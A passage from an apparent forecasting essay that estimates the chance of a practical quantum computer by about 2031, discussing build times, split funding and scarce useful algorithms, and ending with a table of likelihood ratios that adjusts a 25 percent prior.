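Large projects also seem to have a minimum duration. Experts who had run projects in supercomputing, memory chips and nuclear fusion told the National Academies that a complex system takes about 8 to 10 years from final design to demonstration. Even the Manhattan Project, with 130,000 staff and about $22 billion in 2016 dollars, took six years. In 2023, IBM set a date of 2029 for Starling, which also allows six years. If IBM had settled the design by then, a build time of 8 to 10 years would put the machine in 2031–33. Starling is smaller than the machines the National Academies had in mind, so it could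 be quicker to build, but the comparison is a good reason to expect some delay.

A US Department of Energy advisory group heard broad agreement that it was too early to settle on one type of quantum hardware, according to Grassellino's *SCAC Quantum Subcommittee Report* (2026). Firms and governments are therefore dividing their money among several designs, which makes it more likely that one will work but leaves less for whichever one does. McKinsey's *Is winter coming?* asks whether quantum computing could follow the moon landing, where concentrated money and a clear goal brought fairly quick success, but funding for quantum hardware is not concentrated in that way.

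Spending has the least effect on whether anyone finds a valuable use for quantum computers. Theorists cost far less than factories, so firms could easily hire more, but there may be few valuable algorithms to find. A bigger research budget also can't stop classical methods from improving. Engineers have largely achieved several of the eight technical advances that the National Academies said were needed, including low error rates in machines with many qubits and measurements in the middle of a calculation. There has been much less progress on another of the eight, finding commercially useful algorithms for small machines.

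### What should change the estimate

The likelihood ratios below are rough judgements, and each is applied separately to a starting probability of 25 percent. Multiplying ratios from rows that share a cause, such as a technical success at IBM and a budget increase that follows it, would overcount the evidence. Another large budget gets a ratio of only 1.1, below the 1.24 in the example, because it would add little to the evidence from earlier announcements. Technical results and real sales get higher ratios because they are direct evidence about the machine and don't depend on managers' judgement.

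The forecast should also fall as time passes without a practical machine. If the 25 percent were spread evenly over the five years to the end of 2031, a year without one would lower it to 21 percent. Most of the chance is probably in 2030 and 2031, so a 2027 without one should lower the forecast by less.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A company keeps paying for a quantum computer's answers after checking that no classical method is cheaper | 6 | 67% |
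| By the end of 2028, outsiders confirm that a machine has run 100,000 hard operations on 100 logical qubits without discarding runs | 3 | 50% |
| A hardware firm orders parts for dozens of large machines before the first has run | 1.8 | 37% |
| IBM links fault-tolerant modules in 2027, as planned | 1.3 | 30% |
| Another large firm announces a multi-year quantum budget | 1.1 | 27% |
| Quantum share prices double | 1 | 25% |
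| Investment in startups halves and stays low for two years | 0.9 | 23% |
| A large firm closes its quantum hardware laboratory | 0.7 | 19% |
| Classical methods solve the main candidate problems in chemistry at low cost | 0.6 | 17% |
| IBM postpones Starling to 2031 or later | 0.5 | 14% |
| At the end of 2028, machines still do better on general calculations without error correction than with it | 0.4 | 12% |
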